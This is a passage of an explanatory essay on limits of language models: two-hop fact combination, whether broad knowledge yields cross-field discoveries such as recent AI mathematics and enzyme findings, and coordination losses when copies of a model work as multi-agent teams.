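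They used these data to fine-tune, or further train, four existing models. Two were small open models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with about eight and seven billion weights. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

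For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure how much probability the model gave to the correct city when it answered immediately, such as Showing for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Throughout training, this was nearly the same as the probability it gave to a city taken at random from the answers to other test questions, so the models were not narrowly missing the right answer.

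### Where models succeed

Llama 3 8B did better on the same questions when the two facts had appeared together. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned it again, this time on documents that contained both facts about each trio, and it answered some of the two-hop questions without writing anything first. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts it needed, mixed with the facts about ten other trios.

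The result for shared documents is weaker evidence than it seems. If Showing always comes soon after Russ in the training text, a model can learn to expect Showing after Russ without using Hay. The result for prompts does not have this weakness, because the model had never seen these people before. But both facts were in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall them from its weights.

Models can fail even at this easier task. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models from scratch, with between 1.3 and 8 billion weights. One test, seven short sentences long, gives the birth years of three people, says which of them each of three more people shares a birth year with, and asks when one of the added people was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33 percent, and nearly all the models scored within five points of that. The largest models of the standard design,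 the transformer, reached about 50 percent, which is what a model would score if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Mixing in 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

All of these models could find a birth year stated directly in the prompt, with at least 99 percent accuracy when there was no distracting text. They had only been through the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Allen-Zhu thinks this stage should include simple reasoning examples from early on, because it can be hard to teach a model such skills later.

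The best evidence that models can combine facts stored in their weights comes from experiments that mix invented facts with real ones. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. No text linked him to her, so the model could not have memorized the answer.

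They repeated this with 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time, so it had both facts for at most about 65 percent of the two-hop questions. It answered about 20 percent of all the two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. It therefore combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it had both, which is well above chance but far from reliable. Balesni and colleagues also cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found both two-step reasoning inside the model and shortcuts that skip the intermediate step.

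### Why the second step fails

Oddly, a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one, possibly because of the order in which it retrieves them. A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers, and it seems to store facts in particular layers. To answer the question about Russ, it has to identify Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. If the model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay only after passing the layer with the birthplace.

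The order in which the layers store facts can't be the whole explanation. If facts were scattered at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models would have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by confining the marriages to the earlier layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces to later ones, but accuracy hardly changed. They then trained one of the layers to represent the spouse, who links the two facts, whenever the model was asked a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the people in its training examples, but not for anyone else.

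Researchers suspect that a model struggles to combine two facts because the name linking them plays a different role in each. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer from "Russ is married to Hay," and learns what to recall when it reads "Hay" from "Hay was born in Showing." The internal pattern that leads it to write a name may differ from the one that triggers recall of facts about that person. Writing out the reasoning avoids this problem because the model can then read the name in its own text.

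Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in small transformers that they trained from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts, each linking one symbol to another. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop chains, but 5 percent of the facts appeared only on their own. They could therefore test chains in which both facts, only the first, only the second, or neither had been part of a chain in training. They also tested a looped design, which passes everything through the same set of layers twice. The percentages in the table are for this design.

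| First fact | Second fact | Standard design | Looped design, artificial facts | Looped design, facts in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in chains | Seen in chains | Perfect after long training | 100 | 99 |
| Seen only alone | Seen in chains | Improves late in training | 97 | 98 |
| Seen in chains | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97 | 74 |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84 | 62 |

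In the standard design, success depended on whether the second fact had ever been the second step of a chain. Zhang and colleagues traced this to a division of labor between the layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they can do only with facts they have been trained to use in this way.

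The looped design helps because the second lookup goes through the same layers that learned the fact. It also helps a version of Llama trained on facts from Wikidata, an online database (the percentages in the last column), though less completely than it does with artificial symbols. Models already in use would have to be retrained to benefit.

This account would also explain the pattern that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. Hay's birthplace had never been the second step in a chain of facts, whereas the creator of Scala may well have been, since ordinary text often mentions a program, the language it is written in and the language's designer. The account might also explain why countries make better bridges than years, because people write far more about a country's capital or currency than about what else happened in a given year. Both explanations are guesses, but the first would be easy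 to check. If it is right, a model should be much worse at combining a real first fact with an invented second one than an invented first fact with a real second one.

Other training methods can also help models combine facts internally. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), models trained to keep intermediate results in internal "thinking states" did about as well on two-hop questions as models that reasoned in writing, and answered faster. So models' failure to combine facts internally does not seem to be permanent.

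### An internal workspace

Research on what happens inside larger models may explain why a model can recall facts but fail to combine them. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared these models with a theory about the brain. According to the theory, many specialized processes run separately, and a thought becomes available for reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read.

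The researchers looked for internal patterns that, on average over a thousand texts, make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning it had to do silently.

In Anthropic's example, once the pattern for France is active in the J-space, Claude can recall its capital, currency or continent. A bridge has to allow this kind of further recall. Anthropic also reports that the model doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts. A model might therefore learn to recall that Russ is married to Hay without forming a pattern for Hay that other parts of the model can use. This problem would not arise for France, which appears in many contexts in the model's training data.

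Nobody has shown that this is what went wrong with Russ and Hay. The method is also imprecise, since it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token and would miss most chemical names. But if the workspace account is right, silent reasoning is tightly limited. The J-space holds only a small part of what the model represents at any moment, and it operates in the middle layers, so the model may have room for only a few steps before it has to write something down.

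### Knowing which facts to fetch

Written reasoning can only use what the model recalls, and recall depends on the cue. In 2023, researchers described the "reversal curse," in which a model that has learned that Hay was born in Showing may be unable to say who was born in Showing, even though the fact is the same. Balesni and colleagues report that researchers have since found this weakness in models trained on ordinary text, in models trained on large amounts of artificial text, and in models that learned the facts through fine-tuning, so it is not just a side effect of one way of teaching facts. It also means that a model given Russ can recall Showing only if Showing came after Russ in the training document.

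Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can choose the right facts to recall in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. They trained three small models on Wikipedia articles and then asked questions that each required more than one article. Before answering, the models had to write out the titles and contents of the relevant articles from memory.

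Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 percent of one set of questions correctly. Of the titles it wrote down, 71 percent were correct, but even with the right title it got the contents wrong 44 percent of the time. Across the models, about half the wrong titles on this set belonged to other articles in the collection, and the rest did not exist. Written reasoning did not guarantee a good answer on these questions, because the models often recalled the wrong facts or misremembered the right ones.

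The models did better when the training text presented several articles together. With two articles at a time, the share of correct titles rose to 76 percent, errors in the contents fell to 31 percent, and correct answers rose to 72 percent. In further tests on the smallest model, the benefit mostly disappeared when the model could not relate one article to the other while processing them. It also disappeared when the same articles stayed together throughout training, so the benefit seems to depend on presenting each article alongside different ones.

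However, the test came with a list of related articles for every question, and Prato and colleagues drew each group of articles from one of these lists. Somebody had already worked out which articles belonged together, and ordinary training text has no such lists. Balesni and colleagues make a similar point about their shared documents, that models more easily combine facts that people have already identified as related. This is a problem for research, because two findings whose connection nobody has seen are the least likely to appear in the same document.

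### Does written reasoning solve the problem?

There is a good case that the failures without written reasoning hardly matter, because models can usually write before they answer. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, one extra sentence turned chance-level answers into mostly correct ones. Writing a sentence takes almost no time compared with the afternoon that a chemist and a statistician might spend explaining their work to each other. The remedy is also quite general. Allen-Zhu describes earlier experiments in which models could recall stored facts but could not reliably compare or classify them without first writing them down.

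The newest models may need written reasoning less often. On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues found that the gap between answering with and without it may shrink as models get larger, although larger models may just have memorized more answers. None of these two-hop experiments included the frontier models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models still fail.

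A counterargument is that written reasoning worked so well because the questions indicated which facts to look up. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" makes it clear that the model must identify Russ's spouse and then recall that person's birthplace. But "Why does the meter give wrong readings for a few patients?" mentions neither the drug nor the compound it releases, so a model can write pages about faulty circuits and damp strips without ever reaching the two facts it needs.

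A model can't try every combination of facts either. A thousand facts form about 500,000 pairs, by the same formula that Brooks used for programmers, and a million facts form about 500 billion. But a model that reasons in writing can narrow the search. It can list what might differ between these patients and the rest, then the drugs they might take, then what each drug releases. Each line it writes is a new cue for recall and may lead it to facts that weren't in the question.

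Whether the search succeeds could then depend on where it starts. If the model starts from the drugs, it may recall that one of them releases the compound, and then that the compound reacts with the enzyme. If it starts from the enzyme, it may get as far as the compound but fail to recall which drug releases it, because it learned that fact only in the other direction. A person who had read both papers could make the same mistake, but could also go back and look through them. A model with access to a library can do the same, provided it realizes that it should.

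When a question spells out the steps, having the model write out its reasoning seems to fix nearly all of its failures to combine facts, and takes little extra computation. Research questions seldom spell out the steps, so the ability to notice a connection matters more there. Two-hop tests don't measure that ability, because their questions always require exactly the two facts being tested. The workspace study comes a little closer. It found signs that a model had noticed a bug in code it had only been asked to read, but the bug was in the text it was given, so noticing it didn't require connecting two facts from different parts of its training.

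Researchers could test noticing with the same kind of invented facts. They could teach a model about the drug and the strip in separate documents, ask it to list possible causes of the wrong readings, and count how often it names the drug. They could then give the same question to a second model that had learned only one of the two facts, to measure how often a model names the drug without combining them.

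## Whether broad knowledge leads models to connections between fields

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described a case in which two sets of published findings fitted together but no one had connected them. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge." If people miss such connections mainly because they can't read everything, a model trained on the relevant findings should identify many of them.

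### Fish oil and cold fingers

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes contract until too little blood gets through. Swanson compared 34 articles on how certain changes in the blood might relieve the condition with 25 articles on how dietary fish oil causes similar changes. Citations did not connect the two groups, so a reader of one had no reason to look up the other. He proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud patients, which nobody had suggested in print before.

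His reasoning has the form A–B–C. Fish oil (A) changes the blood (B), and changes in the blood affect Raynaud's (C). To search for a treatment this way, a researcher lists the Bs in the literature on a disease, looks up what else affects each B, and keeps any A that no article has linked to the disease. The search resembles a two-hop question with only one end of the chain given. If articles on a disease mention 50 changes in the body, and 40 substances affect each change, there are 2,000 chains to consider. Most will be useless because the effect is too small or the substance does harm in some other way, so someone with medical judgment still has to choose among them.

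The fish oil hypothesis gained some support in 1988, when researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may help them tolerate cold and delay the onset of spasms. Swanson took this as evidence for his view that literatures that ignore each other can yield new knowledge. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes a double-blind trial that randomly assigned patients to fish oil or olive oil. But the trial was small, and we can't tell from one successful hypothesis how often the A–B–C method succeeds.

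### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which have memorized so much of what people know, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice when two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen quotes the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). In 2023 Cowen had quipped that the models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them. By February 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel said he had received no good answers.

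Cowen's quip is still one of the better explanations, because a model normally works only on what someone gives it. The essayist Gwern suggests letting models "daydream" by looking for possible links between distant parts of what they know. This would take a lot of computing time, but the results could help train later models. Slashdot reports another explanation from Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks training produces "overly compliant helpers" that fill in the blanks between known facts but don't question them. This may explain why models had not overturned any theories, but it doesn't answer Patel. Swanson's discovery filled such a blank, and a model that was good at filling them should have made similar discoveries.

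The two-hop experiments suggest another reason: a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. Patel may also have overestimated how readily people make such connections. Millions of people had seen fairly accurate maps before anyone proposed that the continents move, and farmers practiced selective breeding for centuries before Darwin and Wallace applied the idea to nature.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions by other people. The claim had looked like an answer to Patel's question. SoylentNews recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Finding research that he had missed is still useful, particularly when authors use different terms for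 the same thing.

### Mathematical proofs

OpenAI's next claim about an Erdős problem held up. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of the company's unreleased models disproved the conjecture in May 2026. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), nine mathematicians received the counterexample, and Bloom was an author on a paper verifying it.

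TensorFeed, a technology site, argues that this discovery depended on broad knowledge. The question is about geometry, but the answer uses class field towers, an advanced tool from number theory. A system trained on only one of these subjects would have had no reason to combine them. This may be the best case so far of a model benefiting from breadth. But the two subjects were already connected on this problem, since Erdős had used number theory to count the unit distances in a grid of points. The model used a more powerful tool from a field that people working on the problem already knew to be relevant, whereas Swanson connected two literatures whose researchers ignored each other's work.

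On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had chosen the questions. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Almost all of the published results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to OpenAI's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, the model did not need a team of copies to combine its knowledge.

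It is harder to tell how many of these proofs join separate fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) sorts part of the release by subject, but a paper listed under combinatorics may use methods from any field. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes two of the most important papers in more detail. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is a connection within number theory rather than between fields.

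The other paper is about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation when solutions must be whole numbers, and the paper claims to settle the case where they can be fractions. It combines computability, a branch of logic, with the theory of elliptic curves. But the problem had linked logic to number theory from the start, so the model did not have to discover the connection. The proof also depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

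About 42 percent of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof establishes only its formal statement, and Leech and colleagues note that no one had yet confirmed that these statements match the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Fourteen more proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

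In September OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

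A correct proof may also be of little use to people who can't follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a columnist describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight into the bin. Bolton and Dewatripont's theory centers on the time people need to absorb what others send them, and they would still need that time even if one model did all the combining.

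### An enzyme in bacterial viruses

In mathematics, OpenAI gave the model specific questions. Anthropic's biology project, announced in September 2026, comes closer to testing whether a model notices something unprompted. The company's researchers picked a family of enzymes, the reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and let about 950 agents search a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look.

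One AI agent found a row of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a gene for a reverse transcriptase and another for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, point out that ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. A human expert could spot them but can't look through billions of proteins. The agents' advantage was therefore the amount of data they could examine closely. The discovery shows that a model can detect an anomaly, but everything it had to connect was within molecular biology.

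Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory experiments, and other scientists had not reviewed the preprint when the company announced it. The system's function was still unknown. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats intriguing and worth investigating.

A few days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed how independent the discovery was. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. If he is right about the match, the repeats are more likely to be important, but people found them first.

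The match alone can't show whether anything the team wrote to Claude reached Anthropic's agents, for example through training, since two groups that search similar data may find the same thing. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which the agent identifies the repeats by examining the DNA directly. But a model that had learned about the repeats in training might also have been quicker to see that they mattered. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first shared its results.

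In a similar dispute, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age reports that the company denies this.

### From striking cases to a rate

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results such as the unit-distance disproof an existence proof, meaning that they show AI can make important contributions to mathematics. They don't show how often it does. If one laboratory made ten discoveries by trying 20 questions and another made ten by trying 20,000, their announcements could look the same even though their systems had very different success rates.

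OpenAI said it had tried 4,000 problems, so its 372 results amount to about 9 percent. But Leech and colleagues report that the company claims full solutions for only 63 percent of the 372, which lowers the rate to about 6 percent. Further errors would lower it more, and solutions that OpenAI did not consider worth publishing would raise it. The rate also doesn't measure how often models connect fields, because it counts a proof that goes deep into one subject the same as one that joins two.

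Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, one of them in two of four tries. Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, including roughly $20,000 for the original run.

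The test guards well against leaked answers. No solution was known when Bloom chose the problems, and the models had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. But according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release. The success rate evidently depends heavily on the model and the conditions. Writing in Lean alone adds a lot of work. The model's proof about unit distances took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result that the paper could cite.

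A similar test could measure whether models find connections like Swanson's. It couldn't use his fish oil example, because his discovery is in the models' training data. Researchers would need a model whose training data ends at a known date, and pairs of topics that no article had linked by then. The model would rank the pairs, and the researchers would check which ones later articles linked.

Suppose later articles link 20 of 1,000 pairs of topics, and six of those are among the model's top 50. Picking 50 pairs at random would find one on average, but a simple program that always picks the most studied topics might find five, because popular topics eventually get linked to almost everything. In that case, the model's broad knowledge would have added very little. Experts would also have to judge whether the later articles were right, because published links can be false. Even then, the test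 would miss true links that had not yet been published, which can take decades.

Comparing a model with a human team is harder still. Someone independent of both sides should choose the questions, and some tasks should provide only data or a broad topic, because noticing a question is part of research. Both sides would need the same library and a comparable budget, and the result may depend on whether the budget is set in money or hours. At $100 an hour each, a chemist and a statistician could work together for an hour and a half on $300, which is barely enough time to explain their work to each other. Epoch's limits allowed a model up to three days. Judges who don't know which side produced an answer should count the discoveries, the wrong leads, and the time spent checking them.

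## What copies of a model lose when they must work together

Copies of one model start with more in common than the members of any human team, because they share a vocabulary and everything else the model learned in training. But if one copy has read a file that the others haven't, it must put the important parts into a message, and the others must use them. Researchers call each running model an agent, and several agents that exchange messages or files while working on one task a multi-agent system.

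Researchers can measure the coordination loss by giving one model all the information for a task, then dividing the same information among several copies and letting them communicate. The loss is the gap between the two scores. If the single model scores 80 points and the copies score 60, the loss is 20 points, or 25 percent of the single model's score. Missing knowledge can't explain the loss, because the copies are identical to the single model and have the same information between them. Hidden-profile experiments divided information among students in much the same way, but they couldn't measure the loss as exactly because students differ in knowledge and ability.

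### Two copies with half the information each

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of a model with a single model on 32 puzzles, using 11 models. In one puzzle, each copy sees about half the squares of a maze, and the two have to agree on a route through it. In others, each copy has half the links in a family tree, or knows when half the participants in a meeting are free. Neither half is enough to solve the puzzle. The copies message each other until one announces an answer, with a limit of 50 exchanges. A program then scores the answer from 0 to 1. The single model may review its answer once before submitting it, because a partner's replies give a pair several chances to reconsider. Every model tried every puzzle 50 times in each condition.

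Pairs lost 28 percent on average. They lost 44 percent on puzzles about routes and grids, 24 percent on networks and relationships, and 15 percent on schedules and similar assignments. This order was the same for all 11 models. The table gives the average scores.

| Kind of puzzle | One model, complete information | One model, both partial views | Two copies, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and grids | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
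| Networks and relationships | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Schedules and other assignments | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

In the middle column, one model received both halves exactly as the two copies would have seen them and had to combine them alone. It did almost as well as with complete information. On routes, merging the halves lowered the score by about 0.05 points, and doing it with a partner lowered it by another 0.27. Across the three kinds of puzzle, 80 to 86 percent of the loss appeared only when there was a second agent.

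Routes may suffer most because one wrong square makes the rest of the path wrong, whereas a mistake about one cousin affects only the questions about that cousin. The routes were also the hardest puzzles for a single model, which makes it harder to compare them fairly with the other puzzles. The scoring could also exaggerate the loss somewhat, because a small model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out the final answer from each transcript and might misread a long conversation more often than a single model's answer.

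### How the conversations go wrong

To find out why pairs failed, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations, and grouped the descriptions into four stages at which a conversation can break down:

- Grounding means that every claim comes from something one of the agents has seen. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at this with a street map. One of them swapped the rows and columns of its own half and reported walls where there were none, and its partner never challenged them.
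- Querying means asking the partner for a specific fact. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini had six clues each to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing one clue at a time, never asked for any, and stopped after seven messages with one of twelve details right.
- Integration means writing down what both halves show together before proposing an answer. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then ended the conversation.
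- Re-derivation means that the partner works through the answer again before accepting it. In another maze, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall in a certain square, proposed a route through that square, and ended the conversation before its partner could object.

Two thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at two or more of these stages. In another 13 percent, the agents completed all four stages and still got a poor result. A language model labeled which stages each conversation had completed. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of four human experts on a sample of 100 conversations, though less well for re-derivation.

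If bad conversational habits cause the loss, better instructions should reduce it. Sun and colleagues told the agents to give a source for every claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute a partner's answer before accepting it. These instructions recovered about 38 percent of the loss, plus or minus 14 points, which would reduce the average loss from 28 percent to about 17 percent. They helped most with schedules, where they recovered about half the loss, and least with routes, where they recovered about a quarter.

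The agents improved while taking fewer turns, an average of 16 instead of 18, though their messages got longer. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The main results show an average rise of 0.079 points, but the comparison of conversation lengths, which covers 31 of the puzzles, shows a rise of only 0.037.

Adding a few instructions still takes far less time than the months that an engineer and a maintenance crew may need to understand each other. The instructions also worked without any change to the models' weights, which supports the view that the agents could reason well enough but did not use that ability in conversation.

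### From two agents to a hundred

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computing tasks, in 1,620 runs. The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts to the whole team, or shared files. All the agents in a team were copies of the same open model, either DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

The tasks have three levels of difficulty, depending on how much the agents need from one another. To find the largest number in a list, each agent only has to report the largest number in its part. To compute a running total, each agent needs the total from the agents before it. To sort the whole list, an agent may need numbers from any other agent. Liu and colleagues measured success by the share of agents that submitted the correct final answer.

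With GPT-OSS-120B, these teams were less successful than a single agent that had all the data. Teams of two lost 15 percent of the single agent's success on the easiest tasks, 31 percent on the middle level and 49 percent on the hardest. Teams of fifty lost 46, 80 and 100 percent at the same levels.

Each agent always received about the same amount of data, so larger teams had more data in total, and the single agent had to handle all of it. Increasing the size lowered the single agent's success rate too, but less than the team's. On the hardest tasks, the single agent's rate fell from 80 percent with the data for two agents to 27 percent with the data for fifty, while the team of fifty never succeeded.

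The paper's figures also conflict. The comparison with a single agent implies that teams of two succeeded about 62 percent of the time on average, but the main results give 34 percent for the same model and team size. At 34 percent, teams of two would have lost about 61 percent of the single agent's success instead of 31 percent. The loss is large either way, but its size is unclear. Liu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

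Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information but fail to integrate it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88 percent on a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers, but only 62 percent of its agents' answers were fully correct. They infer that the agents had nearly all the information they needed. This is a reasonable guess, but an almost correct answer can also come from incomplete data.

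Their study of the logs is more direct evidence, but it is more mixed, because agents often failed to gather the information as well as to integrate it. About half of some 300 runs succeeded. In 29 percent, an agent received all the data and still computed the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 30 percent, the agents submitted different answers. The most common problem, in 37 percent of runs, was that an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a team of a hundred submitted its answer after receiving data from only 28. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

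The agents were better at organizing themselves. When the task was to find the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is efficient. But on the hardest tasks, none of the runs in which one agent became a hub succeeded, compared with 33 percent of runs without one. Perhaps the hub received more information than it could process, like the overloaded decision-maker in Bolton and Dewatripont's theory, although teams may also have turned to a hub when they were already struggling. A round of planning beforehand helped a little. When agents communicated by direct message, it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on the hardest tasks from about 12 to 18 percent.

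### Which tasks gain from a team

A team can make up for its coordination loss if its members get more done by working at the same time. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues studied when this happens. Every agent had the same tools, and no information was hidden from any of them, unlike in the puzzle experiments. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent it was compared with. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations.

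The agents formed four kinds of team. In one, they worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9.2% | −35% |
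| Office work | 63% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so the best teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35 to 63 percent. The average over all tasks and teams was a loss of 0.3 percent, but that average means little because a different choice of tasks could easily have made it positive or negative.

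Financial analysis divides well among agents. To judge a merger, one agent can read the news and regulations, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study how the merger would affect the company's operations. None of them has to wait for the others, and a coordinator combines their findings at the end. A single agent searched one source after another, and its research lacked breadth and depth.

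In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials, and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe took one step and everyone could already see the materials. The messages about the other two jobs used up budget the team needed for the task.

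Communication uses up part of a fixed budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team with both a coordinator and debates took 44. But removing communication didn't help. Agents that worked independently didn't catch each other's mistakes, and they succeeded in 37 percent of tasks, compared with 47 percent for a single agent and 45 to 48 percent for the teams that communicated.

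Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45 percent of cases. A better agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordinating takes as much effort as before. The table fits this rule only loosely. Some teams improved on a single agent at office work, although it already succeeded 63 percent of the time, and most teams did badly at command-line work, where it succeeded only 34 percent of the time. The rule is also less certain because Kim and colleagues treat the relevant result as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect when they allow for having only six sets of tasks. How well a task divides seems to be a better guide to whether adding agents will help.

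Programming falls between these extremes, because parts of a program can be written separately but have to fit together. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for something like Brooks's law in teams of up to 32 agents that built web applications with the model Kimi K2. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. They treat this as the efficient size, but a team that uses fewer tokens per agent can still use more in total. If four agents use 10,000 tokens each to build a shop's website and eight agents use 8,000 each, the larger team uses 64,000 tokens instead of 40,000. It is more efficient only if its website is better or ready sooner, and this experiment did not measure either.

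Wu and colleagues then organized agents like the surgical team that Brooks favored, with specialists that mostly deal with one coordinator. On five applications, this team completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an existing multi-agent system. But it used four times as many tokens, so it may have done better by doing more work. In a separate comparison, the team completed 86 percent of the functions and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed 82 percent. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took about a third longer. Such a small advantage on five tasks doesn't show that this kind of work needs a team.

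Some programming work divides much better. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, using about 50 AI workflows in parallel. Porting means moving an existing program to a different language or system. The old program shows what each part of the new one has to do, so the workers have much less to agree on than if they were designing it together. They can also compare how the new and old parts behave. We can't measure the coordination loss from this port, because we would need one agent to do the same job for comparison. But the port suggests that the failures of large teams in Silo-Bench were not due to their size alone.

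### Whether better models lose less

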